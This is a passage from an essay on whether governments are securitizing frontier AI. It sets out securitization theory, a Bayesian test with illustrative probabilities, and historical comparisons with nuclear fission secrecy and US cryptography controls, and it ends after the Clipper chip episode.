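# Is frontier AI being securitized? How to tell a national security framing from ordinary defence work

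## What securitization is and what ordinary defence work looks like

Securitization, in international relations, is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. Scholars have used the idea to study migration, disease, climate change and terrorism. It is now relevant to frontier AI because defence and intelligence agencies have taken a close interest in its development. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Armies buy and test almost every useful technology, and most of that activity does not affect the technology's civilian use. The question is whether governments' treatment of frontier AI goes beyond this ordinary defence work.

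The word "securitization" came from banking. Ole Wæver brought it into international relations in 1989, according to Thierry Balzacq's *Securitization Theory* (2011). Wæver and Barry Buzan worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, and other scholars came to call their approach the Copenhagen School. At the time, many researchers wanted to extend "security" beyond military defence to poverty, human rights and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver warned that this would turn every social problem into a security problem and give the state a leading role in all of them.

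### The Copenhagen School's account

Wæver started from the speech act, a term from the philosophy of language for an utterance that performs an action, such as a promise or the naming of a ship. A minister who calls a development a matter of security claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. In Wæver's words, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". The claim has force because it implies that the threat must come before schools, taxes and all other business, since a state that loses control of its own affairs can no longer decide anything else.

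Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the framework's terms with page references. Suppose a health minister tells parliament that a new virus will overwhelm the country's hospitals within weeks, and asks for the power to close the borders by decree. The minister is the securitizing actor, and the population is the referent object, which is what the minister says needs protection. The virus is the existential threat. Parliament is the audience, whose acceptance the minister needs. Closing the borders by decree is the extraordinary measure, an action that bypasses the procedure, disclosure or appeal that would normally apply.

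In the 1998 framework, a referent object can be a state, but also an industry, a national or religious identity, a local species or the planet's climate, so long as it has a legitimate claim to survival. Wæver took a narrower view in 1995, when he held that the concept of security has no settled meaning apart from the state. The broader definition matters for AI because a speaker may name either a country or humanity as the thing at risk.

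Scholars who use this framework set aside the question of whether the threat is real. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet since September 2001 governments have treated only terrorism as an emergency. Securitization can also succeed when the claimed threat is false. *‘Securitization’ revisited* gives the example of President George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Governments can securitize real threats too. If an army crosses the border and the government responds with emergency powers, it has still made a claim, won acceptance for it and stepped outside the normal rules. A finding that governments had securitized frontier AI would therefore not show that anyone had invented or exaggerated the danger. Some critics of the Copenhagen School want more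 securitization in certain fields, such as climate change, where they argue that only emergency treatment would mobilise enough resources.

### From politics to security, and back

The 1998 book places issues on a scale from non-political to politicized to securitized. Governments take no interest in non-political issues. Politicized issues are part of public policy, so they require decisions and money, and people argue about them under the usual rules. Securitized issues are handled outside those rules. The intensity of a dispute is a poor guide to where an issue falls on the scale. A fierce dispute over AI in hiring is still ordinary politics when it plays out through hearings, amendments and lawsuits. An issue can be securitized by an order that nobody may appeal, even if the order attracts little attention.

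A securitizing move is a claim that something is an existential threat, whether or not anyone accepts it. If the audience rejects the claim, the move has been made but the securitization has failed, according to the introductory account on the international relations website E-IR. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, reserves "move" for speakers who can act on the threat themselves or order others to, and calls a warning from anyone else a securitizing request. One advantage of the broader definition for a subject like AI is that it applies the same standard to ministers, company executives and critics.

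Acceptance is the weakest part of the theory. In the 1998 version, a claim needed only enough resonance to make emergency measures legitimate, with little explanation of how an observer would recognise this or whose acceptance counts. When Britain decided to invade Iraq in 2003, for example, the prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over public opinion but obtained Parliament's agreement. *‘Securitization’ revisited* uses Paul Roe's study of that case to separate moral support from a formal mandate, and advises researchers to look for the "enabling audience", whose consent lets the government act. With a technology that private companies build and run, that audience may include the companies.

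The 1998 book is also inconsistent about whether extraordinary measures have to follow. Floyd compares two passages. One lists emergency action among the components of securitization. The other requires only that the speaker argue for the threat well enough to make such action legitimate. On Floyd's reading, a securitization exists once an audience accepts it and succeeds when extraordinary measures follow.

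Desecuritization is the return of an issue from security handling to ordinary politics or markets. Wæver thought "less security, more politics" was usually the better aim. In his main example, Cold War Europe, communist governments in the East regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as a danger to their survival, which gave them a pretext to suppress it. West German leaders responded by helping to stabilise the existing order for the time being, so that those governments would have fewer threats to point to and there would be more room for contact and dissent. Wæver credits this policy with softening the regimes, but the appeal to security stopped working abruptly in 1989, when nobody in the ruling elites was willing to issue the call to order again.

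### Security through routine

In the Copenhagen account, someone warns of a threat, an audience agrees, and the usual rules stop applying. McDonald objected in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security* (2008) that this limits attention to the speech of dominant actors and the moment when they intervene. The rival Paris School, whose central figure is Didier Bigo, starts with the daily work of security officials.

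*Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues, 2010) describes police officers, border guards, soldiers and intelligence officers as members of a "field", a social space in which they compete with one another but share a view of what is dangerous. They apply that view through the tools they use every day. For example, European Union databases sort people who enter and move within its territory into categories, and the police use the stored data to trace individuals. Such databases are under constant pressure to take on new functions. The effects can build up without anyone announcing a threat, and Balzacq holds that a security problem can emerge from practices that nobody designed to create one.

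The group's most telling example is the waiting zone at French airports. French law provides these zones for refugees and unwanted migrants, who are on French soil but legally have not yet entered France. The police can hold people there for longer than ordinary criminal procedure allows, and detainees have little access to judges or appeals. If a detainee has to see a doctor elsewhere, the place of treatment becomes part of the zone. Ordinary legislation created all of this without a state of emergency. *‘Securitization’ revisited* concludes from the case that exceptional measures cannot be the test of whether securitization has occurred.

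### Where the line can run

That conclusion makes it hard to tell securitization from normal government. If we count only dramatic exceptions, we would miss the waiting zone, but if we count every routine of a security agency, we must also count every contract, clearance and licence, and all defence work becomes securitization by definition. Floyd reports that when Jef Huysmans argued for attention to small everyday procedures, Wæver asked how Huysmans would know that they were security at all.

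Floyd describes the exception better. In liberal democracies, governments rarely suspend the law. More often, the legislature passes new laws to deal with the danger, officials receive emergency powers, or the state applies its existing security apparatus to an issue that apparatus has not handled before. This last form is especially relevant to AI, because a government can apply old statutes to a new technology. Floyd's own test for securitization, however, does not require an exception. It requires a claim of threat, a change of behaviour by the claimant or someone under the claimant's orders, and a justification that ties the change to the claim. A defence ministry that called a rival's AI a threat, and gave that as its reason for buying a model, would meet this test. The test therefore cannot separate securitization from ordinary defence work, though it may suit a general theory of security.

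Routine measures count as securitization when they move authority over civilian research, model releases or customers to security bodies, meaning defence ministries, intelligence agencies and other offices that decide on national security grounds. If an intelligence agency tests a new model at the developer's invitation and sends back a list of faults, no authority has moved, because the developer still decides whether to release the model. If the developer has to wait for the agency's consent, authority over the release has moved, even if the consent comes in a routine letter under an old regulation. Authority has also moved if a security office decides which research papers may be published or which civilian customers a company may serve. Judging a particular measure therefore means asking four questions: what the government names as the threat, how far the measure reaches beyond defence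 use, what procedure it bypasses, and whether it lasts and spreads.

This criterion follows the Paris School in not requiring anyone to declare an emergency, and the Copenhagen School in focusing on who may override the normal rules. It would miss a company that quietly reshaped its research to please a military customer, because no authority would have changed hands, although a Paris School scholar could reasonably see security spreading there.

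### What ordinary defence engagement looks like

In ordinary defence work, defence agencies buy and test products, take advice from companies and share information with them under standing rules. An army that wants software to predict when its trucks will break down invites bids, compares them and signs a contract, and a losing bidder can complain. A defence laboratory checks how often a language model mistranslates radio messages. A computer scientist from a private company sits on a ministry's advisory board. A developer that finds foreign hackers in its network tells the national cyber agency, much as a bank would. None of these arrangements gives the agency a say over what the company researches or sells to everyone else.

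Much of this work follows rules far older than today's AI. Procurement is how a government buys goods and services, normally under published rules on competition and appeal. Classification officially marks information as secret and limits it to people with the right clearance. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can go abroad.

Governments apply these rules to radios, satellite images and jet engines, so finding them in the AI industry is weak evidence of securitization. The size of a contract is also weak evidence, because even a very large purchase can be ordinary procurement. What a rule covers is more informative. An army that classifies how it uses a chatbot to plan patrols is keeping its own plans secret, as armies always have. If it classified a discovery that civilian researchers had made with private money, it would be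 governing civilian research.

Writers on technology policy often call AI "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, finds that label too coarse for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across many fields. Max separates commercial systems, which face regulators and public opinion, from state-grade systems under secret command structures, and treats export controls, investment restrictions and visa policies as ways of imposing strategic logic on the commercial side from above. This division is useful because it draws attention to who builds a system and to whom they are accountable. It is harder to apply when a company sells the same model to schools and to a defence ministry. In that case, one has to look at who controls each use rather than at how the system is labelled.

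### Four claims about what the threat is

People who call AI a security issue may be making any of four claims, and they often slide from one to another without notice.

| Claim | What is in danger | Response it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's AI is the threat | The state's military or economic position | Build faster at home; deny the rival chips and tools |
| Theft of AI is the threat | The lead of domestic developers | Tighter security at laboratories; limits on staff and publication |
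| The AI itself is the threat | The public, or humanity as a whole | Tests before release; limits on use; a slower pace |
| A particular company is the threat | Government systems that depend on it | Exclude the company; buy from a competitor |

Some of these claims support each other. A government worries more about theft if it already fears what a rival would do with the stolen model. Other claims conflict, because fear of a rival's AI is a reason to speed up development, while fear of the AI itself is a reason to slow down. An official who urges domestic companies to race ahead has given no sign of accepting that their products are dangerous. Evidence that an audience accepts one claim is therefore weak evidence that it accepts another.

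Some of the claims also fit the theory better than others. Wæver modelled security on a contest of wills, in which one state tries to override another's sovereignty. Partly for that reason, he doubted that environmental damage, which is generally unintentional, should count as a security issue. Claims about a rival's AI or the theft of AI fit his model closely. Claims about danger from the AI itself fit it poorly when the fear is of accidents, and rather better when the fear is of deliberate misuse or of a system that pursues aims its makers did not choose. The 1998 framework covers all of these claims because it allows referent objects other than the state.

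The claim about a particular company is the least relevant to frontier AI as a whole. A government that excludes one developer but buys an equivalent model from another is objecting to the supplier and still accepts the technology. It may also be using security powers as leverage in a dispute about something else. Exclusion would be stronger evidence of how the government views the technology if its stated reason applied to every frontier developer, for instance that no private company should decide what a model the state relies on will refuse to do.

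## How to set up the test

A government that bars one AI developer from its contracts may fear the technology, or it may want to punish the firm. The order looks much the same either way, so an observer who reads it before writing down any explanations can make it fit either one. The observer can guard against this by writing down the competing explanations, and what each predicts, before looking at the evidence.

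Scholars of securitization have often skipped this step. Baele and Jalea's *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory* (2023) reviewed 171 articles published in 15 leading international relations journals between 1995 and 2020. Only 82 had empirical content. Of those, 48 used an identifiable method, and 13 fully explained and justified it. The sample leaves out books and regional journals, where case studies are more common, though Baele and Jalea doubt that this accounts for the whole gap.

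### The case and the rival explanations

The observer begins by fixing the country, the period and the decision to be studied. "Is AI being securitized?" is too broad to answer. A narrower question is whether, during 2026, the US government transferred the power to choose a commercial AI model's customers from its developer to a security body. The period should start well before the most striking event, so that the observer knows what was normal, and run long enough afterwards to show whether the measure stayed in force. The observer should specify the decision because a government can tighten control over foreign sales while leaving researchers free to publish.

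The next step is to set out three rival explanations that cover most of what governments do with frontier AI: securitization, ordinary defence engagement and leverage. Leverage here means using security powers for another purpose, such as punishing a firm or bargaining over trade, without an accepted claim that the technology is a threat.

The test should compare securitization with specific alternative explanations, because "not securitization" covers too many different situations. This follows Fairfield and Charman (2017), *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, a guide to explaining single cases from qualitative evidence. They give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the scene of the crime. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a total stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly,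 a drastic order against an AI company is weaker evidence of securitization if the government might have issued it to win a quarrel.

The explanations also have to exclude one another, or their probabilities will not add up to 100%. Officials can both fear a technology and exploit that fear in a trade negotiation, so the observer asks which explanation mainly accounts for the measure. If the evidence keeps supporting both, the observer can add a mixed explanation, but Fairfield and Charman insist on restarting the analysis whenever a new explanation is added.

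Then the observer writes down what each explanation predicts. If a government has securitized frontier AI, the observer would expect its measures to cover any model with the feared capability, whoever makes it. Security bodies would be expected to gain a say over civilian research, releases or customers, and to keep it after the officials who introduced the measure have left. Under ordinary defence engagement, the rules should stop at the defence agency's own purchases, plans and networks, and a company that loses a contract should still be able to sell the same model to everyone else. If the government wants leverage, the observer would expect it to single out a company or a country, leave equivalent models alone, and lift the measure once it gets what it wants or the drawbacks become too great.

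### The four questions

The observer puts the same four questions to every measure.

1. **What does the government name as the threat?** The text of the order is a better guide than comments to the press, and the point to check is whether its reason would apply equally to other developers' models.
2. **How far does the measure reach beyond defence use?** The people to look for are researchers, customers and companies that have no dealings with a defence agency and now need its permission.
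3. **What procedure does it bypass?** Depending on the measure, the normal procedure might be a published draft, competitive bidding, written reasons or an appeal to a court. The right comparison is with the way the same agency treats other products. A licence decision that nobody can appeal may be routine for jet engines and quite new for a commercial chatbot.
4. **Does it last and spread?** A measure spreads when officials extend it to other models or companies, or when other agencies copy it.

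Reach and procedure help distinguish securitization from ordinary defence work, which rarely affects civilian users and usually follows the rules. They don't help much to distinguish securitization from leverage, because a government that wants to hurt a company may also act without notice and damage its civilian business. The named threat and the duration are more useful for that second distinction.

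### What to look for

Most of the evidence falls under five headings, and each has an ordinary and a securitized form.

| Indicator | Ordinary form | Securitized form |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Officials describe AI as something to govern, with benefits and costs to weigh | Officials call frontier AI a danger to survival and claim a right to act outside the usual rules |
| Personnel | Engineers advise a ministry; former officers take jobs at AI companies | Security officials decide who may work on civilian models or when a company may release them |
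| Procurement | An agency invites bids and buys a model for its own use | An agency dictates what a company builds for, or sells to, its civilian customers |
| Export rules | Published rules restrict listed items for military users or particular countries | An order without notice requires a licence for a commercial model almost everywhere |
| Classification | An agency keeps its own plans and uses of AI secret | The government makes privately funded civilian research secret |

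Speech is the hardest of these to code. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and sorted their language into three kinds. Threat language describes direct harm to something valued and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions and safety margins. Normal political language presents the issue as open to trade-offs with other goods. The code for "security" occurred with "risk" 145 times and with "threat" 90 times, so counting mentions of security would have combined two kinds of argument.

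Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat risk language as a milder form of securitization. That definition is too broad for this test, because a civilian regulator that answers to the courts and requires safety checks may use risk language without giving any authority to a security body.

### Weighing the evidence

An item in the right-hand column does not prove securitization, because leverage might have produced it too. To judge how much the item counts, the observer needs its likelihood under each explanation, which is the probability of seeing it if that explanation is true. Dividing one likelihood by the other gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not help the observer choose between the two explanations.

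The observer also needs a prior probability for each explanation, which is how plausible it seemed before the evidence arrived. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

With three explanations, the easiest method is to multiply each prior probability by the matching likelihood, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an observer initially assigns a probability of 25% to securitization, 45% to ordinary defence engagement and 30% to leverage. A developer then signs a military contract. Later, the government requires a licence for users of one of the developer's commercial models anywhere in the world, a step loosely like a US Commerce Department directive about a named model. The government withdraws the requirement within weeks.

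| Event | Likelihood under securitization / ordinary engagement / leverage | Probability afterwards, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 25% / 45% / 30% |
| Military contract | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.7 | 26% / 47% / 27% |
| Worldwide licence requirement | 0.30 / 0.02 / 0.15 | 61% / 7% / 32% |
| Withdrawal within weeks | 0.3 / 0.7 / 0.6 | 43% / 12% / 45% |

For the contract, the three products are 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 and 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21. Dividing each by their total, 0.77, gives 26, 47 and 27%. The contract barely changes the probabilities because governments buy useful software whichever explanation is true.

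The licence requirement is 15 times as likely under securitization as under ordinary engagement, but only twice as likely as under leverage. Its withdrawal is half as likely under securitization as under leverage, so together the two events favour neither securitization nor leverage over the other. The withdrawal makes ordinary engagement slightly more plausible again, since officials who impose a measure by mistake tend to correct it quickly. Each likelihood for the withdrawal assumes that the requirement already existed because, as Fairfield and Charman stress, the observer has to judge every new piece of evidence in light of the evidence already considered.

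Small changes to the inputs alter the outcome. If a government seeking leverage were as likely to impose the requirement as one that had securitized the technology, the 0.15 would become 0.30, and the final figures would be 30% for securitization, 8% for ordinary engagement and 62% for leverage. Raising the figure for ordinary engagement from 0.02 to 0.10 instead would make ordinary engagement the most likely explanation, at 41%, against 29% for securitization and 30% for leverage. It is therefore worth finding out how often the agency has done something similar to other commercial software. The priors matter less here. An observer who began with equal priors would end with 49% for securitization, 8% for ordinary engagement and 43% for leverage.

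Fairfield and Charman use a case from Chile to show how much the strength of evidence depends on the rival explanation it is tested against. In 2005 the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that favoured the rich. Fairfield attributed this to the president publicly challenging the opposition over inequality during an election campaign. Officials recalled that the government had dropped the same proposal from several earlier reforms because the right resisted it. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under a rival that credited Chile's consensual institutions, since those institutions had not changed. They judged it only about twice as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under another rival, which held that the right's wealthy supporters now had less to lose.

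They treat a ratio of about 1,000 as decisive, and nothing in the AI example comes close. They also concede that assigning numbers to qualitative evidence is fairly arbitrary and can make vague judgements look precise. The numbers are most useful when two people disagree, because they show whether the disagreement is about the starting point or a particular piece of evidence. In the AI example, a sceptic and a believer could agree about the contract and disagree only about the 0.15.

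### How researchers have measured securitization of other issues

Migration into the European Union has attracted much of this work, and researchers disagree about the result. Schmidthäussler and Niemann (2014), in *The Logic of EU Policy-Making on (Irregular) Migration*, analysed 53 documents covering 2005 to 2011, mostly from the European Commission and the EU border agency Frontex. They drew up a table of indicators for two ways of reasoning. Security reasoning involves a specific existential threat from outside, a clear referent object, and temporary, exceptional measures to remove the danger. Risk reasoning involves vaguer dangers, some of which the EU created itself, and long-term management by conventional means.

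Schmidthäussler and Niemann chose irregular migration and border control because securitization was most likely to appear there. Yet the documents seldom described an existential threat and often named no referent object. Many passages blamed poor coordination among member states and treated migration as something to manage. The researchers concluded that risk reasoning dominated. This is a strong negative result because they tested the most likely case. Finding securitization at the border would have been weak evidence about the rest of migration policy.

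Fixing indicators in advance also works well for frontier AI, but some of Schmidthäussler and Niemann's indicators do not. They counted surveillance as conventional and studied only documents, so they could not tell whether border agencies had gained power in practice. They also took short duration as a mark of security reasoning. A test about who holds authority has to count long duration instead, because a developer may recover its freedom when an emergency order ends, but a permanent licensing office keeps making decisions for it.

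Baele and Sterck (2014) reached a different result in *Diagnosing the Securitisation of Immigration at the EU Level* by measuring how strong the security framing was in EU immigration legislation. They found that the EU had securitized immigration overall, but that the framing varied widely between areas such as asylum and legal immigration. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers read different kinds of text and set different thresholds. Using a scale also avoids a single yes-or-no verdict on a whole policy field. An observer of AI can likewise score exports, publication and model releases separately, since a single verdict could hide a large change in one of them.

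Interviews can fill some of the gaps in the documents. In *Tracing and explaining securitization*, Robinson (2017) used interviews and reports outside the academic literature to reconstruct Canada's response to the *Sun Sea*, a Thai cargo ship carrying Sri Lankan asylum seekers. Robinson argues that established ways of thinking inside security organisations pushed officials towards a security response. This is a reason to record which agency first handled an AI issue, as well as what ministers later said about it.

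The coder should record a warning that AI could cause human extinction separately from a demand that security agencies take charge of AI, because the person who gives the warning may oppose the demand. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes a coding scheme that makes a similar distinction, for a study by Arias of how states discuss climate change at the United Nations. Under the scheme, discussion of the climate without any reference to security, conflict, threat or the Security Council does not count as securitization. A warning that rising seas endanger a country's existence is a borderline case if the speaker does not also treat the matter as one for security institutions. Arias argues that the Security Council's permanent members gain by moving an issue there, while small island states, which are among the most vulnerable, may resist because they would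 lose control of the agenda.

*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) shows why the test needs a baseline. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of Chinese scientific papers with foreign co-authors fell in every field. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science and other fields close to military use, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. Much of the overall decline came from the rapid growth of purely domestic research in China. Someone who looked only at computer science might have blamed Western security policy instead.

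Wagner also compared the wording of computer science papers from 2014–2017 with that of papers from 2019–2023. Worldwide, the use of terms with both civilian and military meanings rose by 86% on average, largely because the field had moved towards drones, sensors and autonomous systems. Anyone relying on a raw count would have mistaken this for growing concern with security. Yet some terms became rarer in papers with Chinese authors. Use of "jamming" fell by 51% in these papers but rose by 382% worldwide, and use of "surveillance" fell by 45% but rose by 17% worldwide. Wagner suspects that researchers were choosing safer words, but the samples were small, and the frequency of rare words can vary widely by chance. For AI, the equivalent check is to compare an agency's treatment of frontier models with its treatment of satellites or encryption software over the same years.

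### Common errors

An observer can easily count one episode several times. For example, the government issues an order, the company protests, newspapers report both, and a think tank cites the newspapers. If the observer in the worked example counted the licence requirement twice, the probability of securitization before the withdrawal would be 79% instead of 61%. Several entries that trace back to one decision are a sign of this error. Fairfield and Charman point out that using different sources does not remove the problem, because an official who confirms a newspaper's story in an interview may have learned it from the newspaper. It is safer to score the episode once and use the other sources to check the facts.

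A large number or total value of military contracts does not prove that the government's relationship with AI has changed. In the example, a contract is equally likely under securitization and ordinary engagement, so ten such contracts would leave the odds between the two explanations unchanged. An argument based on totals is flawed if it would apply equally well to an army buying many trucks.

Even a careful test will miss some of what is kept secret. Wagner notes that publication records cannot reveal classified research, or collaborations that scientists abandoned before writing a paper, so they show only the minimum effect of security policy. The same is true of public records about AI. It is a mistake to treat a lack of public evidence as proof that nothing has happened, and a worse one to treat it as proof of concealment. If securitization would mostly happen in secret, that lack is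 only weak evidence against it. Sometimes an observer can find indirect traces, such as a withdrawn paper, a redacted court filing or a new requirement for security clearances in civilian jobs.

Dramatic cases are the easiest to find and therefore the most likely to distort the sample. If every measure on the list made the front page, the observer has probably left out the routine licences officials granted, the drafts they abandoned and the requests they refused. One solution is to collect everything one agency did about AI in a set period. Another is to deliberately study the case where securitization is most likely, as Schmidthäussler and Niemann did, although only a negative result would then be strong evidence about the rest of the field.

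The last error is a definition that no evidence could refute. Someone might count a new control as securitization, its withdrawal as a move to quieter methods, and the absence of any control as a sign that companies already obey. An analyst can detect this error by asking, before looking at the evidence, which findings would lower the estimate. There must be some, because if seeing an event would make an explanation more probable, then by the rules of probability not seeing it must make the explanation less probable. In the worked example, if the government had never imposed the licence requirement, the likelihoods of its absence would have been 0.70, 0.98 and 0.85, and the probability of securitization would have fallen from 26% to 21%.

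## Two technologies with known outcomes, nuclear fission and cryptography

The likelihoods in the worked example were guesses. An observer can improve on them by applying the same test to older technologies whose outcome is known. Nuclear fission and cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, are useful cases because civilian scientists in both fields were publishing openly when the security worries began. The United States gained permanent legal control over information about nuclear weapons, including information that private citizens discover. Its intelligence officials sought similar power over cryptography but failed to get it. The government controlled the export of encryption instead, and had given up most of that control by 2000.

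### Physicists kept fission secret before the state did

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was the first person to press for nuclear secrecy, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. He feared that a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up sets off others, could power a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British colleagues thought the physics wouldn't work and found the idea of secret science alien.

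The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the danger more plausible. Szilard, by then in New York, raised it with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" By mid-March 1939 both men had found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction would need. German troops were by then occupying what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still opposed secrecy but accepted the majority view and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Leading British physicists promised to cooperate with the plan, under which authors would still send papers to journals to prove who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them.

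Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused in early April. They believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then began official research.

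American officials took an interest in fission well before they tried to control it. President Roosevelt received Albert Einstein's letter about a possible German bomb on 11 October 1939, and a new government committee on uranium met ten days later, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history. When Szilard (1940) sent the *Physical Review* another paper in February, the covering letter mentioned the government's interest and recommended inquiries in Washington, where officials had no instructions to give. At a committee meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

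Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before publication. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates his letters to editors to about June. The editors agreed as the French army was collapsing, and the government took no part. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier the answer would have been no, but that now "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

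This self-censorship may have mattered a great deal. The results physicists withheld in 1940 included Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, abandoned it, and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of.

The US Army took over work on the atomic bomb in 1942, in what became the Manhattan Project, and military officers then decided who could know what. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 carried this control into peacetime by creating a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about making or using atomic weapons and the special nuclear material they need. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes such information as essentially "born classified". It is secret as soon as someone creates it, even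 if they are an academic with no government funding, and no official has to classify it first.

A law review article printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found considerable evidence that Congress had government-owned information in mind when it wrote the law, although the wording was broad enough to cover private work. In 1979 the government used the law to obtain a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb from public sources. The injunction ended after a newspaper published similar material. According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000), the courts have never ruled on whether this part of the law is constitutional.

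### The failed attempt to control research on codes

Cryptography, by contrast, belonged almost entirely to governments until the 1970s. In the United States it belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that the NSA regarded the technique as classified, though it acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had worked it out without access to secret material.

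In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the engineering society that published Hellman's work that articles on encryption might break arms export laws. Journalists discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. A Stanford lawyer advised Hellman that publication was legal, but that Hellman himself could go to jail if a court disagreed. That October, Hellman presented two students' papers at a conference to reduce the students' legal risk, and the government did nothing. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted alone.

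The secrecy orders of 1978 were official, issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which requires the Patent Office to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that he could have been fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years for disclosing the invention, and that the order did not say how to appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material was already in print.

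Inman personally approved another order, against a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three other inventors had designed. The NSA's internal record suggests that he acted out of caution, though the order could look like punishment because the inventors had already turned down NSA research contracts and consulting work, as Time reported. A declassified NSA history, which a reader quotes in the comments on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that the agency's research and communications security staff opposed the order because the scrambler used well-known techniques. Its operations staff wanted secrecy, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". The government lifted the order in October 1978.

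Secrecy orders were a routine part of the patent system. An official testified in the hearings published as *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981) that in fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those orders, 200 were on applications that already carried classification markings and 43 were on unmarked ones, about one for every 2,500 applications received. Two orders on code devices were therefore weak evidence of a new policy towards cryptography.

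They were better evidence that an emergency power had remained in force long after the emergency. Congress had allowed secrecy orders to last until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman proclaimed in December 1950, which kept them in force without review until March 1979. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever examined whether an order was justified. The government still has this power, and the Federation of American Scientists counts 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024.

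Inman wanted broader authority, similar to the government's control of atomic information. The resulting bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's internal history, cited by Corrigan-Gibbs. Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and President Carter's administration was protective of academic freedom. In securitization theory's terms, Inman made a securitizing move and the enabling audience rejected it.

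The NSA then turned to money and persuasion. In 1980 it offered to fund work by Leonard Adleman, who had applied to the civilian National Science Foundation for a grant. Adleman refused because he feared the NSA would classify the results. The foundation awarded the grant that December, on condition that he hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them.

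A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel also considered compulsory review of cryptography papers before publication. It instead recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and could ignore its advice. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and that both cases ended in agreement. Davida, the group's only dissenter, warned that voluntary review could lead to compulsory review, but it never did. The National Research Council described the scheme as still in effect in 1996, but Inman recalled that it fell apart after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied.

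### Why export control worked, and then gave way

The US government controlled encryption products more tightly than papers. After the Second World War it classed all encryption equipment as munitions, so each export needed its own licence, naming the customer. The State Department decided on applications with advice from the NSA. This made sense while most buyers were governments, but as computers spread, it gave a security agency influence over ordinary commercial software.

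Diffie and Landau, critics of the policy, explain how an export rule also weakened security at home. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners was expensive, particularly when the two had to work together, so companies often sold the weak version to everyone. Under a 1992 deal, products with keys of up to 40 bits received faster approval. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, and a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

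In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a classified NSA algorithm. Government agencies would hold keys that allowed authorised wiretaps. Nearly all the written comments opposed the proposal. The government adopted it anyway in February 1994, but only as a voluntary standard, and few people bought devices that used it.

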